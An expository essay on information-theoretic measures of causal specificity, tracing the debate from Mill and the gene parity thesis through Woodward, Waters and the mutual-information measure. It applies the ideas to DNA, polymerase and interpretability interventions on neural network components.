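# Information-theoretic measures of causal specificity, from DNA to neural network components

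## Interventions, entropy and the problem of choosing among causes

Causal specificity is the degree to which different states of a cause produce different states of its effect. A radio's tuning dial has high specificity for what the speaker plays, while the on/off switch has very little. Philosophers of biology took up the idea in the 2000s while debating whether DNA is a special kind of cause, and later developed a way to measure it in bits. The measurement requires only a variable that someone can set and an effect that someone can record, so in principle it applies to the parts of an artificial neural network as well as to the parts of a cell. It is harder to say whether ranking causes by specificity would explain anything. That question goes back to the problem of choosing among causes, which is much older than molecular biology.

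### Many conditions, one "cause"

When a burning cigarette starts a forest fire, almost anyone explaining the fire will mention the cigarette and leave out the oxygen in the air, though the fire needed the oxygen just as much. Philosophers use the term causal selection for picking out some of an effect's many causes as the ones that explain it. *Causal selection in context* (2025), which takes the fire example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, points out that this habit is puzzling because, if causes explain their effects, all of an effect's causes belong in the explanation. Scientists who name only one or two need a reason beyond personal preference.

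John Stuart Mill gave the problem its classic form in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*. A man eats from a certain dish and dies, and people say that the dish killed him. The dish does not kill everyone, so Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, including the dish, the man's constitution, his state of health that day and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere. He thought people single out the dish because eating is an event, while the other conditions are states that already existed, so the death seems to follow from the event alone.

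No rule of that kind holds generally, though. One may say that a stone sinks in water because of the earth, because it lies within reach of the earth's attraction, or because it weighs more than an equal volume of water. Mill took the "capricious manner" in which people choose among such answers as the best evidence that no scientific ground separates a cause from a mere condition. In his view, people choose for reasons, but those reasons depend on the speaker's purposes. Someone who says that a man died because his foot slipped on a ladder omits the man's weight because every listener takes it for granted, and someone who blames a law on the chairman's casting vote wants to hold the chairman responsible.

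One common way to choose among causes is to separate triggering causes from structuring ones. This works for the forest fire, where oxygen makes fires possible and the cigarette starts one. It works less well for Mill's stone, where all the conditions people cite are standing ones. *Causal selection in context* asks what property would sort causes into the two groups across cases. Without such a property, the distinction relabels the choice without explaining it.

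A more promising answer, which the philosopher Lauren Ross published in 2019, is that the scientist's interests fix the aim (controlling a disease, say) and the facts then settle which cause serves it best. *Causal selection in context* objects that these two steps are not independent, because research traditions set their aims partly by the kinds of cause they already know how to find and manipulate. The objection is compatible with measuring causal properties objectively, but it means that someone who measures a property correctly must still justify using that property, rather than another, to decide what counts as the explanation.

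### Genes and the parity thesis

Understanding the dispute about genes requires some biology. DNA is a long molecule containing four kinds of base, and the order of these bases is its sequence. The enzyme RNA polymerase moves along a stretch of DNA and builds a matching RNA molecule, called a transcript. In bacteria, this transcript serves as messenger RNA (mRNA), the template from which the cell assembles a protein, with one amino acid for every three bases. In animals, plants and fungi, the cell first splices the transcript, cutting out non-coding stretches and joining the rest. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, points out that a cell can often splice the same transcript in several ways, so that one gene yields several proteins.

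A cell needs both DNA and polymerase to make RNA from a DNA template, but biologists usually say that the DNA determines the RNA's sequence and the polymerase merely helps to make it. Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths, Russell Gray and other proponents of developmental systems theory, a loose family of views, use the need for both to challenge gene-centred biology. They observe that a dividing cell passes on much besides DNA, including organelles, chemical modifications of the chromosomes and gradients of molecules, and they deny that there is any sense of "information" in which only DNA and RNA carry it. Their claim that genes have no special causal role in development is called the causal parity thesis.

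*Varieties of Parity* (Stegmann 2012) distinguishes several readings of the parity thesis, which differ in how much they deny. The thesis may mean only that genes and other factors are all necessary for development, which nobody disputes. It may mean that they all make the same kind of contribution, which is hard to believe of a template and an enzyme, and which Griffiths and Knight dismissed as a parody of their position. On the reading Stegmann calls Millean parity, templates and enzymes do different jobs, but both are causes, and nothing in the nature of causation gives one priority over the other. Lisa Gannett goes further, arguing that practical interests, including the professional interests of molecular geneticists, lead people to single out genes.

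Arguments from specificity are meant to answer the Millean version of parity. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, connects this version directly with Mill's puzzle and sets out to show that genes and the rest of the cell are not on a par. Some other defenders of gene-centred biology had accepted parity as a metaphysical claim but argued that focusing on genes is a good research strategy. Others had looked for a notion of coding that applies only to nucleic acids. Weber places Waters and the philosopher James Woodward in a different camp, which looks for differences among causal relationships without appealing to meaning or representation.

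Success there would not refute developmental systems theory. Many of its proponents accept that causes differ, and according to *Causal selection in context*, Griffiths defends only a limited symmetry of causal information between genes and environment. He later worked with Karola Stotz and other colleagues to develop the measure of specificity that now frames the debate about DNA, so the measure was not devised by one side to refute the other.

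### What an intervention is

Ranking causes first requires a test for whether something is a cause. On Woodward's interventionist account, C causes E if some intervention on C changes E. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The condition about usual causes is the most important part of this definition, as a standard example in *Causation and Manipulability*, the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s survey of such theories, shows.

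Low atmospheric pressure lowers the reading of a barometer and also brings storms. The reading itself has no effect on the weather. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that pressure is low on half of all days, that the barometer reads "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others, and that storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of the others, whatever the barometer reads. On a day when the reading is low, the pressure is low with probability 0.9, and so

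P(storm | reading = low) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Now let someone move the needle to "low" by hand on days that a coin toss picks out. The needle no longer carries any trace of the pressure, and

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

which is simply the overall rate of storms. The "do" is the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(E | C = c) is the probability of the effect among cases where one finds C at the value c; P(E | do(C = c)) is its probability when one puts C there. In this example they differ because pressure is a confounder, a common cause of the reading and the storm.

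Pearl defines an intervention formally. He writes one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and an error term for everything left out. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with one that sets it to a constant, and leaving the other equations unchanged. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock instead list conditions that the manipulation must meet. It must completely control C. It must not affect E by a route that bypasses C, as happens when patients given a useless drug recover because being treated cheers them up. It also must not share a cause with E that affects E by a route that bypasses C. If an experimenter checks the atmospheric pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's needle, the needle's position will still be correlated with storms. Finally, the manipulation must leave the other causes of E unchanged.

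Even many observed correlations can fail to determine what causes what. *Causation and Manipulability* gives an example with three measured variables, in which Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V are error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V), which does not contain Y. The first equation and this new one imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z as the original pair. But if the equations are read causally, an intervention on Y changes Z under the original pair (provided c is not zero) and does not under the rewritten pair. Only an intervention or prior causal knowledge can distinguish the two pairs.

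The definition of an intervention uses causal terms, so it cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. It is still useful because experimenters can, and routinely do, check whether a manipulation of C was clean without already knowing whether C affects E.

The interventionist test makes causal selection difficult because it counts so many things as causes. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Biological Information, causality and specificity*, note that a gene counts as a cause of a trait because a mutation would change the trait, and that a feature of the environment counts by the same test. Woodward's criterion also counts omissions. A sentinel's absence from his post is a cause of an army's being surprised, because posting the sentinel would have changed the outcome, though Mill denied that the absence produced the surprise. If anything, interventionism therefore makes Mill's list of conditions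 longer. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, responds by describing ways in which the relationships on the list differ. A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. It is proportional if changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect and the description of the cause includes no irrelevant detail. His third characteristic, specificity, is the one that lends itself to measurement in bits.

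### Entropy and mutual information

The units come from Claude Shannon's information theory. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die has six equally likely faces and an entropy of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. Load the die so that six comes up half the time and each other face one time in ten, and the entropy falls to 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 5 × 0.1 × log₂ 10, or about 2.16 bits. The loaded die can still land in six ways, but a gambler who bets on it is less in the dark.

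Suppose next that a friend looks at the die and reports only whether the number is odd or even. Call the report Y. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one has learned Y:

H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y).

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty that the report brings:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

With the fair die, a report of "even" or "odd" leaves three equally likely faces, so log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty remain and the report conveys 1 bit. With the loaded die, the report is "even" 70% of the time. "Even" leaves 1.15 bits of uncertainty, because six is much more likely than two or four, and "odd" leaves 1.58 bits.

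| | Fair die | Loaded die |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the face, H(X) | 2.58 bits | 2.16 bits |
| Left over after the report, H(X \| Y) | 1.58 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Mutual information, I(X; Y) | 1.00 bit | 0.88 bits |

The rule that connects faces to reports is the same in both columns. The mutual information differs only because the faces have different probabilities. Anyone who uses mutual information to compare causes therefore has to assign a probability to each state of the cause, and that choice can change the result of the comparison.

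Mutual information is also symmetric. X carries exactly as much information about Y as Y does about X, so the measure alone cannot identify which is the cause. Causal explanation runs in only one direction. Ross (2024), in *Explanation in Biology*, recalls the flagpole example, which was a problem for an earlier theory of explanation as deduction from laws. Given the sun's position, one can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but only the pole explains the shadow.

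Mutual information also doesn't distinguish causes from correlates. With the invented numbers above, the barometer's reading and the storm have about 0.17 bits of mutual information on ordinary days, but none when a coin toss determines the needle's position. Stotz and Griffiths therefore measure specificity as the mutual information between the effect and interventions on the cause, which makes the measure directional, unlike ordinary mutual information.

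### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. A neuron is a single unit with one activation for a given input. Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Besides neurons, transformers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is computing a prediction. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field that studies the insides of such models, gives the example of induction heads, which help a model predict B after the sequence ABABA because B followed A earlier.

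Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because one neuron may be active for several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and its strength on a given input can serve as the value of a single variable that researchers can read or change.

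Researchers commonly change a component's activation by ablation or steering. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or another uninformative value, such as its average over many inputs. Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, often a multiple of one feature's direction. Ablation with a fixed value matches the definition of an intervention exactly. Steering matches it less closely because the original activation still contributes to the sum, so the component's usual causes still partly determine its value.

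The effect of interest is usually the model's output distribution, which is the probability it assigns to each possible output, such as each possible next token. This distribution can change considerably while the most probable token stays the same.

Correlations in a neural network, like the one between a barometer reading and a storm, don't establish causation. A researcher may find that a neuron is active whenever the input is in French, or train a small classifier (a probe) to detect French from a layer's activations, without learning whether the model uses any of this to produce its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that critics have long faulted probes for this lack of causal grounding. A purely correlational finding does not qualify as "mechanistic" interpretability on the strictest definition they give.

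Intervening is far easier in a network than in a brain, but researchers still face Mill's problem of choosing among many causes. Changing any one of a great many components will alter the output distribution at least slightly. A complete causal account would be useless to a reader, as Saphra and Wiegreffe say of complex causal models in general, so some causes have to be left out. People tend to keep the causes closest to the outcome, much as Mill observed of the man and the dish. Researchers can intervene on any layer, so they don't need to limit themselves to the last one, and some look for a causal abstraction, a simpler, higher-level causal model that remains faithful to the detailed one. Ranking the components by specificity would also shorten the list, but it would keep the components as they are.

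## How Waters and Woodward define a specific cause

### The dial, the switch and Lewis's notion of influence

Woodward compares a radio's dial with its switch. Both count as causes of the sound on the interventionist test, but only the dial can change the station from the news to a concert.

Waters and Woodward both start from a definition that the philosopher David Lewis published in 2000. Weber (2006) quotes it in full in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*. Lewis uses "alterations" to mean versions of an event that differ a little in when or how it happens. An event C influences an event E when many alterations of C would have brought about corresponding alterations of E, not all of them the same. In an example that Woodward takes from Lewis, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. If she had thrown it a little earlier, the bottle would have shattered a little earlier,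 and if she had thrown it harder, the glass would have scattered differently.

Lewis meant influence to define causation itself. Woodward wants to distinguish between kinds of causal relationships, and Lewis's definition is too easy to satisfy for that purpose. The radio's switch influences the sound, because flipping it a second later makes the sound start a second later. A dial with a hundred positions and only two stations would also qualify, because only some of the resulting versions of the effect have to differ. Waters combines influence with a requirement that the cause actually vary. Woodward sets stricter conditions on how the states of the cause and the effect match up.

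### Waters on actual difference makers

Waters calls anything that passes Woodward's test for causation a potential difference maker. He then asks which of these causes made the difference in a particular population. Weber illustrates the idea with a box of dry matches, all surrounded by air, of which only one lights. That match needed oxygen to light, but all the matches had oxygen. Striking made the difference, because only the match that lit was struck.

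As Weber sets out the definition, X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if it meets four conditions:

1. X causes Y.
2. Y really varies among the individuals in the population.
3. The causal relation between X and Y holds across the values that other factors really take in the population.
4. The real variation in X fully accounts for the real variation in Y.

Waters's example is the fruit fly experiments of classical genetics, and a simplified version shows what "fully accounts" means. Suppose that half the flies in a laboratory stock have red eyes and half have purple eyes. The two groups carry different versions (alleles) of one gene, and all the flies live at the same temperature on the same food. Flies with the same allele have the same eye colour. If an experimenter gave every fly the same one of these two alleles, their eyes would no longer differ. Setting any other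 variable, such as temperature or the supply of some protein, to a value already found in the stock would leave the flies' eye colours unchanged.

This last requirement excludes background conditions because it limits the experimenter to values that already occur in the population. If every fly has the same temperature, setting one fly's temperature to that of another changes nothing, even though a much colder room might have changed its eyes.

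Waters also defines *an* actual difference maker, which need only account for part of the variation. If the laboratory kept half the flies in the cold, and cold darkened their eyes, then the gene and the temperature would both be actual difference makers.

These definitions don't require a cause to have many states. The fly gene has two alleles in this population, which makes it more like a switch than a dial. The same is true of the cause in a 1956 experiment that Weber analyses. Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat worked with tobacco mosaic virus, a strand of RNA inside a protein coat. He put RNA from a strain called HR into coats from other strains and infected plants with the hybrids. The plants then produced virus particles with HR coats. The RNA therefore made the difference to the coat protein, and not the other way round. Weber concludes that RNA was the actual difference maker, although the cause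 variable had only two values, HR and not HR.

### DNA, polymerase and splicing

DNA sequences, unlike the two strains of virus, come in many varieties. Stegmann reconstructs Waters's argument for a single bacterium, which at any moment contains many RNA molecules with different sequences. These molecules were transcribed from different DNA templates but by the same kind of RNA polymerase, since bacteria have only one. Swapping the templates would change the RNA sequences, but swapping one polymerase molecule for another in the same cell would not. DNA is therefore the actual difference maker for the RNA sequences in that cell. It is also a specific one, because many different templates yield correspondingly many different transcripts.

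For bacteria, then, Waters can separate DNA from polymerase without appealing to specificity. He needs specificity for eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. Eukaryotic cells typically have three kinds of RNA polymerase, and the protein factors that direct splicing vary too. These are all actual difference makers for the cell's proteins, along with DNA. Waters argues that DNA is a *specific* actual difference maker, in a sense he takes from Lewis's concept of influence.

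Weber and Woodward give different accounts of how much Waters claims for DNA. Weber, who worked from Waters's paper before it was published, reports him as holding that DNA is the only specific actual difference maker even in eukaryotes. According to Woodward, who discussed the paper later, Waters claims this only for RNA as the cell first transcribes it, and allows that splicing agents are also specific actual difference makers for the mature RNA that results from splicing.

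Woodward reads Waters as conceding that DNA is not the only specific cause of exactly the molecules that the cell translates into protein. DNA could still be *more* specific than splicing, and Weber notes in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that Waters tentatively accepts this in a footnote. But in 2007 nobody had a way to measure degrees of specificity, and researchers later disputed whether measurement favours DNA over splicing.

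### Woodward's condition INF

Woodward's definition spells out what it takes for the states of a cause and an effect to match up. He calls it INF, short for influence. It concerns a mapping F from the possible states of the cause, C₁ to Cₙ, to the possible states of the effect, E₁ to Eₘ, and it has six parts:

- The cause and the effect each have a number of different possible states.
- For many states of the cause, each leads to a single state of the effect, and not to one on some occasions and another on others. In mathematical terms, F is a function or close to it.
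- Not too many states of the cause lead to the same state of the effect, so F is close to one-to-one.
- Some state of the cause leads to each of most states of the effect, so F is close to "onto".
- F correctly describes what would happen to the effect under interventions on the cause. A mere correlation is not enough.
- The time and place at which states of the effect occur depend in a similar way on the time and place at which states of the cause occur.

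A few imaginary radios show why the requirements about matching are separate. Suppose that there are four stations, A to D.

| Control | What each setting brings in | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good dial | 1: A; 2: B; 3: C; 4: D | Nothing |
| Loose dial | 1: A or B; 2: B or C; 3: C or D; 4: D or A | A setting does not fix the station |
| Coarse dial | 1 and 2: A; 3 and 4: B | Several settings do the same thing, and C and D are out of reach |
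| Short dial | 1: A; 2: B | C and D are out of reach |
| On/off switch | On: sound; off: silence | There are only two states |

The switch's two states match the two states of its effect perfectly, so it fails only the requirement of having a number of different states. It looks like a poor control mainly because the listener cares about which station is playing. If the effect were whether the radio makes any sound, the switch would give complete control and the dial would give none. Specificity is therefore a property of a cause and an effect together, and changing the description of the effect can reverse the ranking of two causes.

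INF uses phrases such as "many", "not too many" and "close to", so a relation can satisfy it to a greater or lesser degree. Weber takes the degree to depend on how many states the mapping connects and how close it comes to pairing them off exactly. INF doesn't provide a way to weigh these two factors against each other, so it leaves open whether a hundred-position dial that sometimes slips is more specific than a ten-position dial that never does. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, also finds more than one dimension in Woodward's analysis and criticises an earlier treatment for relying too heavily on one of them. The mutual information measure that Griffiths, Stotz and their colleagues later proposed combines Weber's two factors into one number.

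### One cause, one effect

INF applies to a single cause and a single effect. Woodward identifies another sense of "specific", in which a causal relation is specific to the extent that the cause has just one effect and the effect just one cause. He finds this sense in the work of the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, who imagines a gene that causes intellectual disability and, as a result, muteness. Kendler calls muteness a "nonspecific" consequence of the gene, even though it is the narrower of the two conditions. Woodward takes Kendler to call it nonspecific because it is only one of the gene's many effects.

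A cause can be specific in one sense but not the other. A drug might let a doctor lower blood pressure in fine steps but also damage the liver and disturb sleep. It would satisfy INF well with respect to blood pressure but fall far short of the ideal of one cause and one effect. Woodward connects this ideal with intervention, which should change its target without changing other causes of the effect. Pounding an almond into paste changes its colour, but it changes so much else that it is a poor way to intervene on colour.

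The ideal also applies to the states of a single cause and a single effect, where each state of the cause goes with one state of the effect and vice versa. *One-to-one specificity* is the degree to which a relation achieves this. *Range of influence* is the number of distinct effects one can produce by setting the cause. The on/off switch has perfect one-to-one specificity for sound and silence, but a range of only two. DNA has an enormous range of influence over proteins, but imperfect one-to-one specificity. There are 64 possible triplets of bases and only 20 standard amino acids, so different DNA sequences often yield the same protein.

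Woodward's analysis includes two other characteristics, stability and proportionality, which are distinct from both kinds of specificity. A dial that works only in cold weather can be highly specific but very unstable. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "red or not red" is a more proportional description of the cause than a list of shades, even though it has only two states.

Woodward is more cautious than Waters about what such properties justify. He denies that specific causes are always more important or better targets for research. Smoking, for example, is non-specific in the second sense because it has a great many effects, and the fact that virtually all of them are bad is a strong reason to reduce smoking. Woodward claims that specific relations offer a distinctive kind of control, whether or not anyone wants it. Waters needs a stronger claim, because he wants to show that biologists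 have good grounds for focusing on DNA.

### Whether specificity is a kind of invariance

Weber's 2006 paper proposed a simpler account, in which specificity is a special case of invariance, a concept already in Woodward's theory. A generalisation is invariant if it still holds when someone intervenes on its variables. Coulomb's law of electrical attraction holds for any values of its variables, while the rule connecting a light to its switch covers only two positions. Hooke's law falls in between, because it stops holding when a spring is stretched too far.

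Weber supposes that a function f maps each state xᵢ of a cause, from x₁ to xₙ, to a state yᵢ of an effect, from y₁ to yₙ. If this function is invariant, then for every i, yᵢ would occur if someone set the cause to xᵢ. Weber points out that this is just Lewis's condition for influence, and concludes that causal specificity is "nothing but" invariance for two sets of discrete variables.

So even a light switch is specific to some extent, unless we set a minimum number of states. Weber sees no principled way to choose that minimum, so he treats specificity as a matter of degree. On his account, eukaryotic polymerases have a little of it, because the cause has three values and the effect only two (a given gene is either transcribed or not). Splicing factors have more, chemical modifications of the chromosomes have perhaps more still, and DNA and RNA sequences have the most. Both sides of the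 parity debate had been asking whether DNA has some causal property that everything else in the cell lacks. Weber replaces that property with one that many parts of the cell have in different amounts.

Woodward praised the paper but rejected the definition, because a relation can be invariant and connect discrete variables without being one-to-one or onto. Such a relation can also connect variables that have only two values, or fall short of the ideal of one cause and one effect. He thought Weber's condition had more to do with stability than with specificity. The coarse dial in the table illustrates his point. Settings 1 and 2 bring in A, and settings 3 and 4 bring in B. This rule may hold under every intervention anyone can make, but a listener still gets only two stations from four settings.

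Woodward's objection works against Weber's slogan but less well against his argument. Weber's argument assumes from the start that f pairs each xᵢ with its own yᵢ, and he does say that specificity requires such a mapping. But the relation is specific because of the pairing, and invariance only establishes that the pairing is causal. The restriction to discrete variables is also doubtful. Weber uses it to exclude most environmental factors, but it would also exclude an ordinary tuning dial, which turns continuously.

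What has lasted from Weber's proposal is the claim that specificity comes in degrees.

### Does the choice of population settle the answer?

Waters wanted to show that genes and the other causes in a cell differ ontologically, meaning that the difference exists in the world and does not merely reflect the interests of the person explaining. He anticipated the objection that the difference does depend on those interests, because somebody has to choose the population. He replied that people's interests determine which effects they ask about, but not what causes those effects.

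In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, Northcott (2009) agrees that the choice of an effect can depend on interests without making its causes depend on them. He also agrees that, once someone has specified a population and a difference within it, the facts determine the actual difference maker. But he objects that choosing a population limits the values that the causes may take, as well as specifying an effect.

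Suppose a fly without a certain protein would develop eyes of a different colour, just as a fly with a different allele would. The gene is the actual difference maker and the protein is not, but only because the flies in the stock have different alleles and all have the protein. If someone added a few flies that lacked it, the protein would become an actual difference maker too, even though the biochemistry of the original flies would be unchanged. As Northcott understands Woodward's theory, the range of values a cause may take is part of what defines the cause, so the choice of population partly determines what the cause is.

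Northcott adds that earlier theories already let the facts settle the matter once someone has chosen which values count. Waters's account would add something new only if the facts also determined which values count, and they do not.

This defeats the claim that DNA has a privileged status independent of anyone's choice of question, but it leaves Waters with a weaker claim that is still useful. Mill thought that people could give different answers about the same sinking stone because they had different purposes. Two geneticists who agree on the flies and the difference to be explained cannot disagree in that way about the actual difference maker. Similarly, someone who asks why the RNA molecules in a bacterium differ from one another cannot choose which other molecules in the bacterium vary. A biologist who wants polymerase to be the actual difference maker has to find a different cell or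 ask a different question. So Waters can say that DNA and polymerase are not on a par as explanations of the differences among the RNA molecules, though he can't extend the claim to every question about how the cell makes RNA.

Cases without any variation are harder for Waters's account to handle. He accepts that biologists who could study only a single protein molecule would have no basis for saying that DNA, and not polymerase, determined its sequence. Stegmann finds this hard to believe because polymerase is insensitive to which bases it joins. He also thinks Waters's position conflicts with how biologists have reasoned. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA containing only the base uracil to a cell-free system that makes proteins. The system produced chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. They concluded that the RNA acted as a template, although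 neither the RNA nor the product varied.

Nirenberg and Matthaei also tried other artificial RNAs, which produced no protein, so a defender of Waters could argue that the template did vary across the experiments as a whole. Stegmann replies that the amino acids varied too. In some trials they kept the uracil RNA and supplied different amino acids, and only phenylalanine gave a product. On Waters's definition, the amino acids were actual difference makers in those trials, yet Nirenberg and Matthaei gave the determining role to the template.

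*How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* defends Waters by arguing that an "actual population" can be a natural one as well as a laboratory one. DNA varies in nature, so it can be an actual difference maker there even if it doesn't vary in a particular test tube. This answers Stegmann but strengthens Northcott's objection, because the person explaining has more populations to choose from. The broad reading of "actual" also helps with artificial causes. Baxter (2015), in *Engineering Novel Proteins with Orthogonal tRNA*, thinks Waters's view wrongly excludes engineered transfer RNA, but on this reading the molecule is part of an actual population once someone has put it in a cell.

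Woodward's INF deals with the single template more directly because it counts possible states of the cause. Even a lone DNA molecule is specific for its transcript, since a different sequence would have produced a different transcript. Weber thinks Waters can accept some of this. He reads Waters as requiring that many, but not all, of the cause's states occur in the population, so states that never occur can still add to its specificity. It is then hard to say which possible states count, because sufficiently contrived interventions could also get a huge variety of products out of the cell's other machinery. Weber therefore proposes counting only the states that biologically normal interventions could produce.

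## Specificity as mutual information under intervention

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, combined Weber's two factors, the number of states and how cleanly they pair off, in one number. They define the specificity of a cause C for an effect E as the mutual information between interventions on C and the resulting values of E:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

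The hat means that someone sets C by intervention. H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect while the interventions are going on, before one learns which value C received. The second term is a conditional entropy, with interventions in place of observations:

H(E | Ĉ) = Σ p(c) H(E | do(C = c)).

The weights p(c) are the intervention distribution, the probabilities with which someone sets C to each of its values. Kevin Korb and colleagues had published the same measure in 2011 and called it causal power. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, says the two groups reached it independently.

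### Scoring the radios

The imaginary radios from the discussion of INF are good test cases. Suppose someone chooses each setting equally often, and the loose dial lands on each of its two possible stations half the time.

| Control | H(E) | H(E \| Ĉ) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dial (four settings, four stations) | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Loose dial (each setting brings in one of two stations) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
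| Coarse dial (four settings, two stations) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Short dial (two settings, two stations) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| On/off switch (for sound or silence) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The good dial scores highest, as it should. The other controls have different faults but the same score, because each gives a listener as much control as a perfect two-way switch. Bourrat suggests reading every score this way. A cause that scores x bits has the same range of influence as a perfect dial with 2ˣ equally likely positions, whatever its own mapping looks like. The score therefore does not show whether the mapping is one-to-one, and Bourrat proposes a separate quantity to measure that.

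The formula also resolves the comparison that INF left open. A ten-position dial that never slips scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A hundred-position dial that slips one time in ten, landing at random on one of the other 99 positions, loses 1.13 of its 6.64 bits and scores 5.51. It would have to slip about 36% of the time for its score to fall to that of the smaller dial. Someone who cannot tolerate any slips may still prefer the smaller dial, since mutual information weighs unreliability in a fixed way that need not match the user's own priorities.

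### Why the measure has a direction

Mutual information is still symmetric in this formula. If we set the DNA in many cells and record the RNA, the RNA records carry as much information about the DNA settings as the settings carry about the RNA. The direction comes from the choice of which variable to set. Replacing a cell's DNA template changes the transcript, but adding a different transcript ordinarily leaves the DNA unchanged, so I(RNA; DNÂ) is nonzero and I(DNA; RNÂ) is zero. The two quantities can differ because they come from different experiments.

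*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2023) formalizes this argument. It proves that, in causal models without loops, its closely related measure can be non-zero in at most one direction. It also shows how badly a ranking can go wrong without interventions, using the example of an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. Warm weather and advertising each raise sales by one level. Half of all days are warm, and the shop advertises on a quarter of days. Warm weather also brings out people in shorts.

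The number of people in shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, while advertising has 0.41. A shopkeeper who used these figures to decide how to raise sales would wrongly choose to hand out shorts. Under intervention, the score for shorts drops to zero, because changing what people wear does not change the weather, while the score for advertising stays at 0.41 bits.

That last figure depends on how H(E) is defined. Simoes and colleagues use the entropy of sales before anyone intervenes, which is 1.41 bits. Fixing the advertising leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather, so the difference is 0.41 bits however often the experimenter advertises. The difference is a true mutual information only if H(E) is the entropy of sales during the experiment. With that definition, an experimenter who advertises on half of the days gets 0.5 bits, and one who advertises every day gets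 zero because the advertising never varies.

The choice of H(E) matters because Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz have claimed that causation is equivalent to non-zero specificity, and Simoes and colleagues offer a counterexample. With one choice of probabilities, a variable Y equals 1 nine times in ten when nobody intervenes. Setting X to 0 leaves that rate unchanged, and setting X to 1 lowers it to one time in ten. X controls Y, yet the uncertainty about Y is 0.47 bits in all three situations, so subtracting one entropy from another gives zero. If a coin toss decides the value of X and H(E) is computed over the whole experiment, Y equals 1 half the time, H(E) is 1 bit, and X scores 0.53 bits. The counterexample therefore applies only to the version that starts from the undisturbed entropy, not to true mutual information. A mutual information of zero means that the effect has the same distribution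 whichever of the tested values the cause takes.

### DNA, polymerase and a ranking that reverses

Griffiths and colleagues tried their measure on a very simple model of a cell. The DNA has one of four equally likely sequences, and the polymerase is present with probability p, independently of the DNA. The cell makes the transcript that matches its DNA if the polymerase is present, and no transcript otherwise. The RNA variable therefore has five outcomes, the four transcripts and "no RNA".

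Each transcript has probability p/4, and "no RNA" has probability 1 − p. One can split the uncertainty about this outcome into two steps. The first is whether the cell makes any RNA, with entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The second is which of four equally likely transcripts it makes. This adds 2 bits with probability p, so H(RNA) = h(p) + 2p.

Setting the DNA removes the uncertainty about which transcript the cell would make. It leaves h(p) of uncertainty about whether the polymerase is there, so

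I(RNA; DNÂ) = h(p) + 2p − h(p) = 2p.

Setting the polymerase settles whether the cell makes RNA at all. When the polymerase is present, 2 bits of uncertainty about the sequence remain, which comes to 2p on average. Hence

I(RNA; POL̂) = h(p) + 2p − 2p = h(p).

| Probability that polymerase is present | DNA | Polymerase | More specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 bits | 0.81 bits | Polymerase |
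| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | Neither |
| 0.9 | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits | DNA |
| 1 | 2 bits | 0 | DNA |

Griffiths and colleagues used p = 0.5 and concluded that, on their assumptions, the two causes are equally specific. They tie, even though DNA looks like the dial and polymerase like the switch, because polymerase is absent half the time and changing the DNA then has no effect. If polymerase is rarer still, it becomes the more specific cause. The chemistry is the same in every row of the table, so chemistry alone cannot settle which cause is more specific. Griffiths and colleagues conclude more generally that the specificity of a variable "is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of that variable".

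The reversal is easy to produce here partly because the model has only four DNA sequences. With n equally likely sequences, DNA scores p log₂ n, while polymerase still scores h(p), which is at most 1 bit. With 1,024 sequences, DNA scores higher unless polymerase is present less than about 0.27% of the time. A defender of DNA can therefore say that the ranking holds over nearly the whole range of p for any realistic number of sequences, provided they are equally likely. In general, DNA scores p × H(DNA), and if nearly every cell has the same sequence, H(DNA) is close to zero no matter how many other sequences are chemically possible.

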